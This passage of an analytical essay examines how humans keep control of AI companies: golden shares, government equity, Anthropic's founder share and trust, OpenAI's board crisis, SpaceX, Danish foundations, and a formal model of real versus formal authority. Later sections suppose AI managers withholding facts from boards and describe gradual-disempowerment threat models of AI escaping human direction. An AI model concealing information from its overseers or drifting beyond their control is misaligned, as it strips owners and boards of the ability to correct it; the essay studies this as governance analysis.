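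Cooley and colleagues fear that the precedent would let the committee "effectively nationalize" any American business with a conceivable link to security. That seems exaggerated, since most of the vetoes are specific, though the last one is vague enough to cover a good deal. A European court would probably have asked what interest each veto served and whether a judge could review a refusal. Nippon accepted the vetoes as a condition of the deal and has little reason to challenge them now.

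### China and Australia

European governments took golden shares in companies they were selling, whereas China has taken them in companies it never owned. ECGI reports that in 2023 the Chinese government acquired golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent, the country's two largest technology companies, and that these may be only the visible part of a wider network of influence. The stakes are usually around 1% of a subsidiary and come with a seat on its board. The Chinese state has many other ways to pressure technology companies, so it is hard to tell how much influence the shares add, though a board seat at least gives officials regular information from inside the company.

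The shipbuilder Austal, Australia's largest defence exporter, offered the Australian government a golden share in 2025. The government received a right to information about Austal's defence shipbuilding subsidiary, vetoes over some of the subsidiary's decisions, and an option to buy it if control of Austal changed hands. ECGI calls the arrangement "self-imposed" and sees it as a defence against unwanted buyers. Austal's managers and the government may both prefer to keep a foreign bidder out.

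Austal's terms come closer to meaningful human control than most golden shares do. To use a veto, a government needs to know what decisions are being made, and an information right helps it find out. The purchase option also gives it a way to respond if a new owner ignores its wishes. No government has yet had to use such an option in a dispute over Austal, so its practical value is uncertain.

### Government stakes in AI companies

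After the US Steel deal, the Trump administration took equity in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. The largest was the chipmaker Intel, where the government converted grants into about 10% of the company at $20.47 a share. *Wind of change*, an article in an investment newsletter, describes this as a passive holding without a seat on the board. The stake cost $8.9 billion and would be worth about $52 billion at the roughly $120 a share that Intel later traded at.

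AI companies were among the first to suggest something similar for themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" through which Americans would share in the gains from AI. The administration held talks with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by early July the company had offered the government 5% of its equity. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger stake. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half of every "systemically important" AI company, from model developers to chipmakers, and make annual payments to every American (Wu, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, 2026). By November, some Democrats were considering their own version of the administration's deals, while others questioned how it had negotiated them and who benefited, according to International Business Times' *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (2026).

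Wu asks which arrangements share the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. The examples so far vary widely in how much they do either.

| Arrangement | Government's equity | Government's control |
|---|---|---|
| US Steel | Practically none | Vetoes over listed decisions and one director |
| Intel | About 10% | No board seat |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Small, unless special rights came with it |
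| Sanders's bill | 50% | Potentially large, depending on the votes |

A government with 5% of the ordinary shares could not decide any vote at a company where someone else holds a majority of the votes, and even half of the equity might not give it control. The website corsummit (2026) says that the fund in Sanders's bill would hold voting rights. But if a company has a share that always carries 50.1% of the votes, as at least one AI developer does, the government's half of the ordinary shares would carry half of the remaining 49.9%, or about 25%. To get more, Congress would have to override the company's charter as well as take the stock.

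### The arguments for and against

The main argument for public equity is that taxpayers already help pay for AI. The newsletter article *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs* lists research grants, power infrastructure and early defence contracts, and asks why private investors should keep the whole gain. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America Incorporated* (2025) describes a similar view of industrial subsidies and recommends a professional fund to manage the government's growing shareholdings. Intel's rise makes the financial case look strong, but Intel is one investment that did unusually well.

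This argument supports a claim on profits, but it doesn't show that the government would oversee AI companies well. Ownership may even make oversight harder. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) sympathises with the plan's aim but cites Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, whose stakes in oil companies do not seem to have made them greener. The essay argues that dependence on oil companies has held back the Norwegian government's own climate policy, and it recommends separating efforts to share the gains from efforts to control the companies.

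Equity gives a government a reason to be too lenient with an AI company. If the government owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the public fund $50 billion and shrink every citizen's annual payment. A government with a US Steel-style veto and no equity would lose no money from the rule, but it could also block a good decision without losing money, for instance to save jobs in a state where an election is close.

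Critics on the left and right doubt that government stakes like the one in Intel would serve the public. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* argues that the deal strengthens an already powerful company and weakens the state's ability to direct the economy. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) opposes any government stake, arguing that political influence slows companies down and rewards connections. It cites research on state-owned enterprises, as well as what it calls a "lost decade" of broadband at Deutsche Telekom. It also says that AI developers need speed, talent and a tolerance for risk, and that all three suffer when the government is an owner.

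The Institute uses "golden share" to mean a partial equity stake, which obscures the difference between owning part of a company and being able to stop it. Much of its evidence concerns companies in which the state had large holdings, so we can learn little from it about a narrow veto with no equity. The Institute's argument is also about performance, and someone who wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous AI project may accept a slower company in exchange.

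The more practical difficulty with vetoes is listing the decisions they cover. US Steel's list covers plants, jobs and investment because everyone involved knew what a steelmaker might do that the government would dislike, and it still left out moves to non-union plants. An AI developer's most important decisions may be about how it trains a model or which tasks it gives it, and officials would have to describe those decisions before they knew what they would be.

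## How have AI companies arranged control, and has it held?

Three large American AI developers have separated control from ownership, each in a different way. At Anthropic, seven founders share a majority of the ordinary votes, while an independent trust chooses most of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board. At SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, Musk personally holds control. Only OpenAI's arrangement has faced a serious public test, in November 2023, when its directors dismissed the chief executive and took him back four days later. Danish foundations have controlled large companies for much longer, and in 2025 one of them replaced most of a company's board and the change lasted.

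| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds control | Founders have 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects four of seven directors | A foundation appoints and removes every director | Musk, through high-vote shares |
| Can new shares dilute it? | No | Not the power over the board | Not the power to decide on Musk's removal |
| Can the holders sell shares and keep it? | Founders can part with nearly all their ordinary shares | Yes, because the power over the board doesn't depend on the size of the stake | Only while Musk keeps most of the high-vote class |
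| What ends it | Founder share: fewer than three founders left for 90 days. Trust: no end date | No end date | Musk losing the majority of the high-vote class |
| Who can override it | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | State attorneys general can enforce the terms or agree to change them | Nobody outside the class, except perhaps a court |

### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026, selling the public 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Each Class A share has one vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes four other classes. Class F is a single share, held by the founders, with 50.1% of the general vote. Class T is also a single share, and it lets the trust elect most of the board. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which can be voted on only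 a few matters. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, have the same claim on profits as Class A but no general vote.

Palantir's fixed-percentage share brings its founders' total to just under half of the votes. Anthropic's carries a majority by itself, and its founders can also vote their ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to roughly a tenth of the company.

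Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than its founders do but have no say in general votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both held as Class N shares. If either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer, its shares generally become Class A and gain votes. Those votes come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders share, so Class F loses no voting power.

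The founders can use their majority only if most of them agree on how to vote Class F. Otherwise, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one is undecided, while 70% of the Class A votes go against it. Class F then also goes 70% against, and the proposal fails. Disagreement among the founders therefore gives ordinary shareholders a power they otherwise lack. It also makes each founder's personal votes more important. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

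Class F disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, the number who must agree shrinks as founders leave. Four of the seven must agree now, but if only three were left, two could direct half of the company's votes. Most of the founders are in their thirties or forties, so the arrangement could last for decades.

Their financial stake could become very small in that time. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still help decide how Class F votes. Three founders who did so would together own less than 0.1% of the company.

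Bebchuk and Kastiel, who studied controllers with tiny stakes, would consider this close to the worst case. Someone who wants Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit may see it differently, because a founder with little equity loses little by delaying a profitable model. The structure is partly intended to create the weak financial incentive that worries investors, though it also leaves the founders free to pursue bad ideas at other people's expense. *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, published by The Information, reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special class of shares before the listing. People who bought shares in November could read the terms before buying.

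### A trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic set up a trust to try to keep its mission going after its founders die or leave. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial interest in the company who choose and remove part of its board. Legally it is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. Its aim, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and the trust's Class T shares have no end date.

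Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management. A rule against owning shares cannot prevent the prospect of a job at the company from influencing a trustee's decisions, though Cuéllar's move does not show that this happened.

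In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, called the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He also called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped pick the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

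The trust's majority on the board is less secure than its four seats out of seven suggest. One of the four requires an additional approval, and in early October 2026 one was empty because the trust had not replaced a director who resigned in May. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board then had three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break most ties.

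The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It works mainly through the directors it picks, who can help dismiss a chief executive. Its most direct influence on AI models comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But the board and the trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' AI (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). This gives the trust a say over an excuse that would be tempting if Anthropic were racing other developers. But that say comes from a company policy,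 which is easier to change than a charter.

The founders and the trust can each stop the other from selling the company. Under Delaware law, a merger generally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. The trust's directors can refuse to propose one, and the founders can vote it down. A buyer who went around the board and bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote.

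### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the outside lawyers who had drafted it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it could be amended in several ways. One let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard, because the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. But *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that if stockholders could overrule the trustees, and outsiders didn't know how many votes that took, nobody could be confident that the trust would ever do something stockholders disliked.

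In a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, scholars preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Investors may tolerate a body that can sacrifice their profits if they know they can remove it for performing badly. But they would be most tempted to use that power when the trustees were doing what Anthropic had appointed them to do.

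The terms stayed secret until just before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticised the secrecy on 22 October. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from Class E, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. Outside investors probably have much less influence over the trust's future than under the 2023 design, since the largest of them hold shares with no general vote.

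Suppose the board, led by the trust's directors, dismissed Amodei, and the other founders objected. Class F would not let the founders remove those directors, because only the trust can. But they could appeal to the staff and, with enough support, overrule the trust. Any board can find it hard to resist founders and staff acting together, and at Anthropic they would have a legal route as well as being able to threaten to resign. If AI systems came to do most of the work, the founders might have far fewer employees to persuade.

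Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. He doubts that the trust is well suited to that role, because it looks to him more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. This view has some support, since the trustees include an economist, a security expert and a physicist, but no one known mainly for AI safety research. But experience in central banking or national security may help a trustee stand up to a powerful industry.

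Another weakness is that few parties can make the trustees follow the trust agreement. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' holding company can each enforce it. Other shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. If about two-thirds of Anthropic's shares are Class A, that stake is about 1.1 billion shares, roughly as many as the company sold in the entire listing, and would have cost more than $90 billion at the offer price.

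Sharma sees this as a gap in investors' protection. An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, raised the opposite worry, that investors might use their enforcement right to control the trustees. Its author was told that the right applies only when the trust breaks its rules. A high threshold protects the trustees from harassment by investors, but it also leaves nobody outside the company who can easily go to court for the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit.

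### The dismissal OpenAI's board could not enforce

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that arm, and investors could not vote for directors. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. On paper, few large companies have given their directors so much freedom from investors.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as the board's chair. They clearly had the legal authority to do both.

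The directors lost control of the company over the following weekend. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let them sell some of their holdings. On 21 November the company agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

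The directors met the condition for meaningful human control that requires the power to decide otherwise, one of four, and they used that power. But they could not get their decision carried out. They had also complained that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, so their information was poor. Most of them eventually lost their power to decide, although no shares changed hands and nobody amended the charter to remove it.

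The directors' handling of the dismissal may explain part of the failure. They gave staff and investors almost no explanation and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A later independent review, which Stokel-Walker summarises, found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of a concern about AI safety. Defenders of the outcome can fairly say that employees and investors corrected a poor decision. We therefore can't infer from this episode whether staff would have revolted against a board that had stopped a dangerous model and explained why.

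The 2023 dispute over OpenAI's chief executive showed that practical power in the company lay with its staff. OpenAI's models and computers would have been worth much less without the people who knew how to build and run them, and those people could move to Microsoft within days. In an AI-run firm, the threat of mass resignation would matter much less. That might make it easier for a board to enforce a decision against a popular executive, but it would also remove the staff as a check on a bad board.

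### What OpenAI's 2025 restructuring changed

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed loosening its nonprofit's control to raise money more easily. Former employees, charities and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because they supervise charities. OpenAI revised the plan in 2025, and in October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic has the same legal form. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the equity. Stokel-Walker reports that under the agreement with California, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director. Anthropic's trust has less power, since it elects only four of seven directors. The Foundation would keep its right to choose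 the board even if new shares reduced its 26% stake.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. In Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh the two against each other.

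The main doubt is whether the Foundation's directors would use these powers, since many of them also sit on the board of the company they supervise. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she thinks directors with both roles will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits", and that outsiders have little information to judge them by.

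OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, though he also attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. The two can object, but they cannot outvote colleagues who sit on both boards. Day to day, an internal group assesses the risks of each model, and Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the final decision to release it. The safety committee can stop a release he wants only if it knows enough and acts soon enough.

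Public officials can enforce OpenAI's structure, which gives it one clear advantage over Anthropic's. An attorney general doesn't need a 10% stake to act and, unlike the founders, has no job at the company to protect. But officials can also agree to relax the terms. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune that if the structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. An elected official would then have to weigh a charity's mission against the interests of a very large local employer, and might have less expertise than the company's lawyers. The agreement has so far kept formal control with the nonprofit, but no public dispute has shown whether the Foundation could enforce a decision that Altman and the staff opposed.

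### SpaceX and control by one person

SpaceX has no independent trust or foundation above it. Musk holds most of the high-vote shares, and only holders of that class can remove him, so he decides whether he stays. When SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, xAI's work came under the same arrangement. Investors who bought shares in the June 2026 listing accepted that arrangement.

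This kind of rule protects a founder for longer than extra votes alone. In the earlier example of a company with 20 ten-vote shares and 80 one-vote shares, suppose one founder owns 12 of the ten-vote shares. If the company issues another 300 one-vote shares, the founder has only 120 of 580 votes, about 21%, and could lose a general vote. But the founder still owns 60% of the ten-vote shares and can't be removed without agreeing to it. That percentage falls only if the founder sells or gives away ten-vote shares, or the company issues more of them to someone else.

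Supporters of this kind of control can argue that it makes clear who is responsible, and that a founder with a large fortune in the company bears a large part of any loss, unlike a trustee or a founder who has given most of the stock away. They can also argue that powerful technology would be more dangerous if controlled by whoever happened to assemble a majority of shares.

Critics such as Davis answer that nobody can correct a controller who errs or changes his mind. xAI's history gives them some support. Musk set it up in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a status that legally committed it to a public purpose. It had dropped that status by May 2024, but this became widely known only more than a year later. By contrast, two attorneys general got involved at OpenAI when a change threatened the nonprofit's control.

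Of the three structures, SpaceX's depends most on one person. If Musk died or became unable to act, control would depend on who received his shares and whether those shares kept their extra votes. An arrangement like this keeps a human in charge in the narrow sense that one person holds the power, but it provides no one to step in if that person becomes inattentive or comes to rely on AI advice without checking it.

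### Foundations that have kept control for decades

Northern Europe has a much longer record of companies controlled by bodies that have no owners. These bodies, called industrial foundations, are nonprofits that hold controlling stakes in ordinary businesses. Typically a founder gives the foundation shares and cannot take them back. The foundation's board uses the votes from those shares to oversee the company and spends the dividends on charity, research or the founder's family. The Danish brewer Carlsberg, shipping company Maersk and drug maker Novo Nordisk all have such owners, and the German engineering company Bosch has a similar arrangement.

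Founders can lose control when they die, divorce or sell shares to pay for something like a house. A foundation avoids these problems, and its charter often forbids it to sell its controlling shares. Its board generally appoints its own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. In theory, companies controlled this way should be run lazily, since nobody at the top gets rich from good management and no outsider can take the company over.

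The evidence contradicts at least the strong form of that prediction. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that foundation-owned companies performed no worse than the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer.

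These results are encouraging for anyone who wants control to last, but they don't prove that foundations cause companies to survive. Founders usually give away businesses that are already profitable and established, and such businesses tend to live longer under any owner. Low debt also helps a company get through bad years, but a family owner could also choose to borrow little. Rare dismissals of managers may reflect patience or a board that is too slow to act.

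The need for capital can also put pressure on foundations. For most of its history, the Carlsberg Foundation had to own at least 51% of the brewery's share capital, which limited how much stock the company could issue. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter so that it needed only 25% of the capital, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. This let Carlsberg raise money for a large acquisition the following year. The foundation kept control by accepting a wider gap between its share of the votes and its share of the equity, as American founders do. An AI developer that needs far more capital than a brewery would reach such a limit much sooner.

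### How Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares through a holding company and casts about 77% of the votes. Novo Nordisk became one of Europe's most valuable companies by selling diabetes and obesity drugs, then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. Its share price fell steeply, and in May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would leave.

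In October the company's board, chaired by Helge Lund, wanted to add some new directors and keep most of the old ones for continuity, but the Foundation wanted a more thorough change. Lund and the six other independent directors said they would step down, and at a shareholder meeting in November the Foundation used its votes to elect replacements. The Foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years, also became the company's chair.

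Critics objected that one person now led both the company and the body meant to supervise it, and that minority shareholders had no real say. The Foundation replied that the company had been slow to respond to a changing market and needed new directors quickly. It will take years to judge whether the change improves the business, but the Foundation did have the formal power to replace the board when it wanted to.

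Several differences may explain why the outcome was not the same as at OpenAI. The Foundation removed directors rather than a popular chief executive, and it had a successor ready who knew the business well. Novo Nordisk's value also lies largely in patents, factories and approved drugs, which employees cannot take to a competitor. OpenAI's directors had no comparable control over what made their company valuable. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but owning shares does not in itself provide any of these advantages.

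AI developers have copied only parts of the Danish model. Anthropic's trust has the self-renewing board but no equity, so it cannot fund its own staff from dividends, and the founders' separate majority limits its power. OpenAI's Foundation is closer to the Danish model, since it has a large stake and power over the whole board. Under Danish law, a public authority must also approve changes to industrial foundations' charters and can remove board members who neglect their duties. The state attorneys general play part of this role for OpenAI, but Anthropic's trust has no such public supervisor.

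## If humans keep the votes, do they decide what an AI-run firm does?

Humans could hold every vote in an AI-run firm and still decide little of what it does. Voters can reject a proposal, but if they know of no better alternative, they will usually accept what the manager suggests. The result then depends on how closely the manager's aims match the owners'. Economists studied this problem in human organisations in the 1990s. AI could make it worse, because a firm that runs on software can make more decisions than people can follow and has fewer employees who might object. AI could also help owners, by following their instructions more exactly than a human manager would or by studying the company for them.

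### When approval becomes a formality

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, such as an owner or a board, who has the right to decide, and an agent who works for the principal. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look the same until someone studies them, and at least one would do serious harm. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*.

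A principal who is informed picks the best project, whatever the agent suggests. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes the project that suits the agent best. The principal approves it, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the agent's favourite is at least not harmful. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*,

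even though the principal may overrule every proposal. The principal has formal authority throughout, but in these cases the agent has real authority.

How much this costs the principal depends on the agent's aims. Let *c* be the part of the best possible profit that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite project. If the best possible profit is 1, and the cost of the principal's own effort is left out, the principal's expected benefit is

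*E* + (1 − *E*)*ec*.

Suppose a company makes 100 major decisions a year and its board has time to study 60 of them, so *E* is 0.6. AI managers then speed up the company until it makes 1,200 a year. The board still studies 60, so *E* falls to 0.05. The manager is informed about 90% of decisions in both cases.

| | Board studies 60% of decisions | Board studies 5% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| How often the manager's choice prevails | 36% | 86% |
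| Owners' benefit if the manager mostly shares their aims (*c* = 0.9) | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Owners' benefit if the manager mostly does not (*c* = 0.3) | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The owners have the same votes in both columns, but when the board is uninformed, the outcome depends on the manager's aims. The owners lose about a tenth of their benefit to the board's ignorance if the manager shares their aims, and more than half if the manager does not.

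Owners can also become richer while controlling less. Suppose an AI manager with a *c* of only 0.3 is informed about 99% of decisions and makes every project three times as valuable. The owners' benefit is then about 1.0, compared with 0.71 under a human manager with the same aims who is closely watched by the board. But the AI system's choice now prevails 94% of the time. This would be acceptable to investors who care only about money, but not to anyone who wants humans in charge of the firm.

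The right to decide still has some value to an uninformed board. The principal in the model approves everything because the agent's favourite project is never harmful. If that project could be harmful, the principal can refuse to approve any project until the agent proves that it is safe. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the principal can verify at once. An AI manager could show its board a signed contract, but the board would have to take a forecast of how customers will react to a price rise largely on trust.

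### Why owners might not find out more

Owners can choose to learn more, but they have less reason to when they trust the manager. Suppose becoming informed with probability *E* takes effort of *E*²/2, measured in the same units as the owners' benefit. The owners then do best by setting *E* equal to 1 − *ec*. If *e* is 0.9 and they believe *c* is also 0.9, they choose to be informed about only 19% of decisions. If *c* is really 0.3, they should have chosen 73%. Their mistake cuts their benefit from 0.80 to 0.41, or from 0.54 to 0.39 after subtracting their effort. They may take years to discover the mistake, because they would have to check more decisions to notice it. An AI manager with a long record of good results could easily lead owners into this error.

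Time pressure has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the owner can hold back a new product while investigating it, but loses profit every day. Let *h* be the chance of finding the best choice on the first day of investigation. Ignoring interest, the owner should approve the product without any check if the number of days before it becomes obsolete is less than

*c* / (*h*(1 − *c*)).

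With a *c* of 0.75 and a 5% chance of success, the limit is 60 days. If an AI-run firm replaced its products every ten days, an investigation would be worth starting only if the chance of success were above 30%.

Owners with small stakes also gain little from paying attention. Aghion and Tirole show that when several owners share the profits, each may leave the monitoring to the others. Special shares can make this worse, because founders who have sold most of their equity keep the votes but have little financial reason to stay informed. Founders who care about safety may have other reasons to do so.

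The power to overrule an agent can make the agent less open. In the model, an agent whose aims differ from the principal's may withhold information that would help the principal investigate, because a well-informed principal is more likely to reject the agent's proposal. It is unclear whether AI systems have private aims as managers do, but training that rewards a system for making sales could teach it to leave out facts that might lead the board to cancel a sale.

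Owners might find an AI manager easier to supervise in one respect. Human subordinates put less effort into developing ideas if they expect their superiors to overrule them, so a company can benefit when its managers are too busy to interfere. An AI system would probably work just as hard under close inspection, so its owners could check its work as much as they had time for.

### When a firm no longer depends on people

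*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the pessimistic argument beyond missing information. It distinguishes two ways in which people influence large institutions. They have explicit influence when they vote, strike or boycott a product, and implicit influence because institutions need their labour and judgment. Workers have received around 60% of American national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have had to attract workers and please customers, whatever their other goals.

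Special shares protect only explicit influence, such as votes. An ordinary company's directors also rely on employees who question the figures or refuse to hide a safety defect. If AI systems do those employees' jobs, shareholders can still vote on the annual report, but there may be no employee who knows enough to contradict it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect explicit influence to weaken too. They argue that AI systems would work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee closely, and that firms that insisted on close oversight would fall behind their rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. A board might then have the legal power to reject a plan but have nobody who could explain the alternatives.

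The result could be "relative disempowerment", in which people remain wealthy but direct less and less of the economy. The owners who tripled the value of their projects and lost most of their real authority are a small example. Shareholders might not notice that they were losing control while their dividends were rising. In the worse case, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

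The argument is weaker where it treats every loss of human labour as a loss of human control. Employees restrain owners as well as serving them, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. If AI systems faithfully carried out their owners' instructions, automation would shift power from workers to owners. Many people would object to that, but humans would still be in charge. Humans in general would lose control of a firm only if its AI managers had different aims from its owners, or if something outside the firm pushed both in a direction neither would choose.

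Some pessimists think that owning capital will not preserve human power, and compare human shareholders to Europe's landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the wealth and much of the political power. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, even in countries that had no political revolution. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and landowners did not know what a site was worth to a factory owner, so they could not charge rents that captured the whole gain. If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% in each round of growth, it halves after 69 rounds, or after seven if it shrinks by 10%. Shareholders might understand an AI-run firm's new businesses as poorly as landowners understood steelmaking.

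The comparison is imperfect. Many heirs of the nobility are still rich, so their families lost relative power more than income. The industrialists who overtook the nobility could also own what they built, while AI systems generally can't legally own property. A closer parallel would be an industrial revolution in which the industrialists all worked for the landowners and wanted them to prosper. The landowners would probably have kept their power without understanding steelmaking. In the model, *E* would be low but *c* would be close to 1.

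*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an end state in which people still vote and approve budgets while AI systems make the decisions that matter. In its simulation, institutions pass the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if people have procedures for challenging AI decisions. Sahoo wrote the feedback loops into the equations, so these figures are not forecasts. The paper is more persuasive in arguing that people lose the ability to make judgments if they stop making them, since a board that has approved every proposal for ten years may find it hard to reject one.

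### Can instructions replace managers?

Automation might instead strengthen owners by reducing the need for managers who use their own judgment. Fagan argues that delegating a decision is less useful when the decision is computable, meaning someone can calculate the best answer from known facts. Owners can then work out the answer themselves, or tell a machine to do so continuously. They could also move a routine activity into a separate company and write detailed instructions into its charter.

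In the model, a rule of this kind settles a decision in advance the way the owners want. In the worst case in the table, the board studies 5% of decisions and the owners' benefit is 0.31. If rules worked perfectly and covered half of the firm's decisions by value, the benefit would rise to 0.65, close to the 0.71 that owners get when they study most decisions themselves.

Rules will probably help less than this in practice, because the decisions that are easiest to write rules for are often the least important. A firm's rules might cover 90% of its decisions but only 20% of their value, in which case the benefit would be about 0.45. Fagan accepts that some changes can't be foreseen and that every corporation so far has relied on managers' discretion. The AI system may also fail to follow the rules. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, lost track of its own attendance policy.

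### Could AI keep shareholders informed?

Shareholders could use their own AI. Most small investors own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. Large fund managers have begun to offer these investors a choice of voting policies, such as one that gives weight to environmental goals, but only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every investor an AI representative. It would learn the investor's views from questions and interviews and estimate how likely the investor is to support each proposal.

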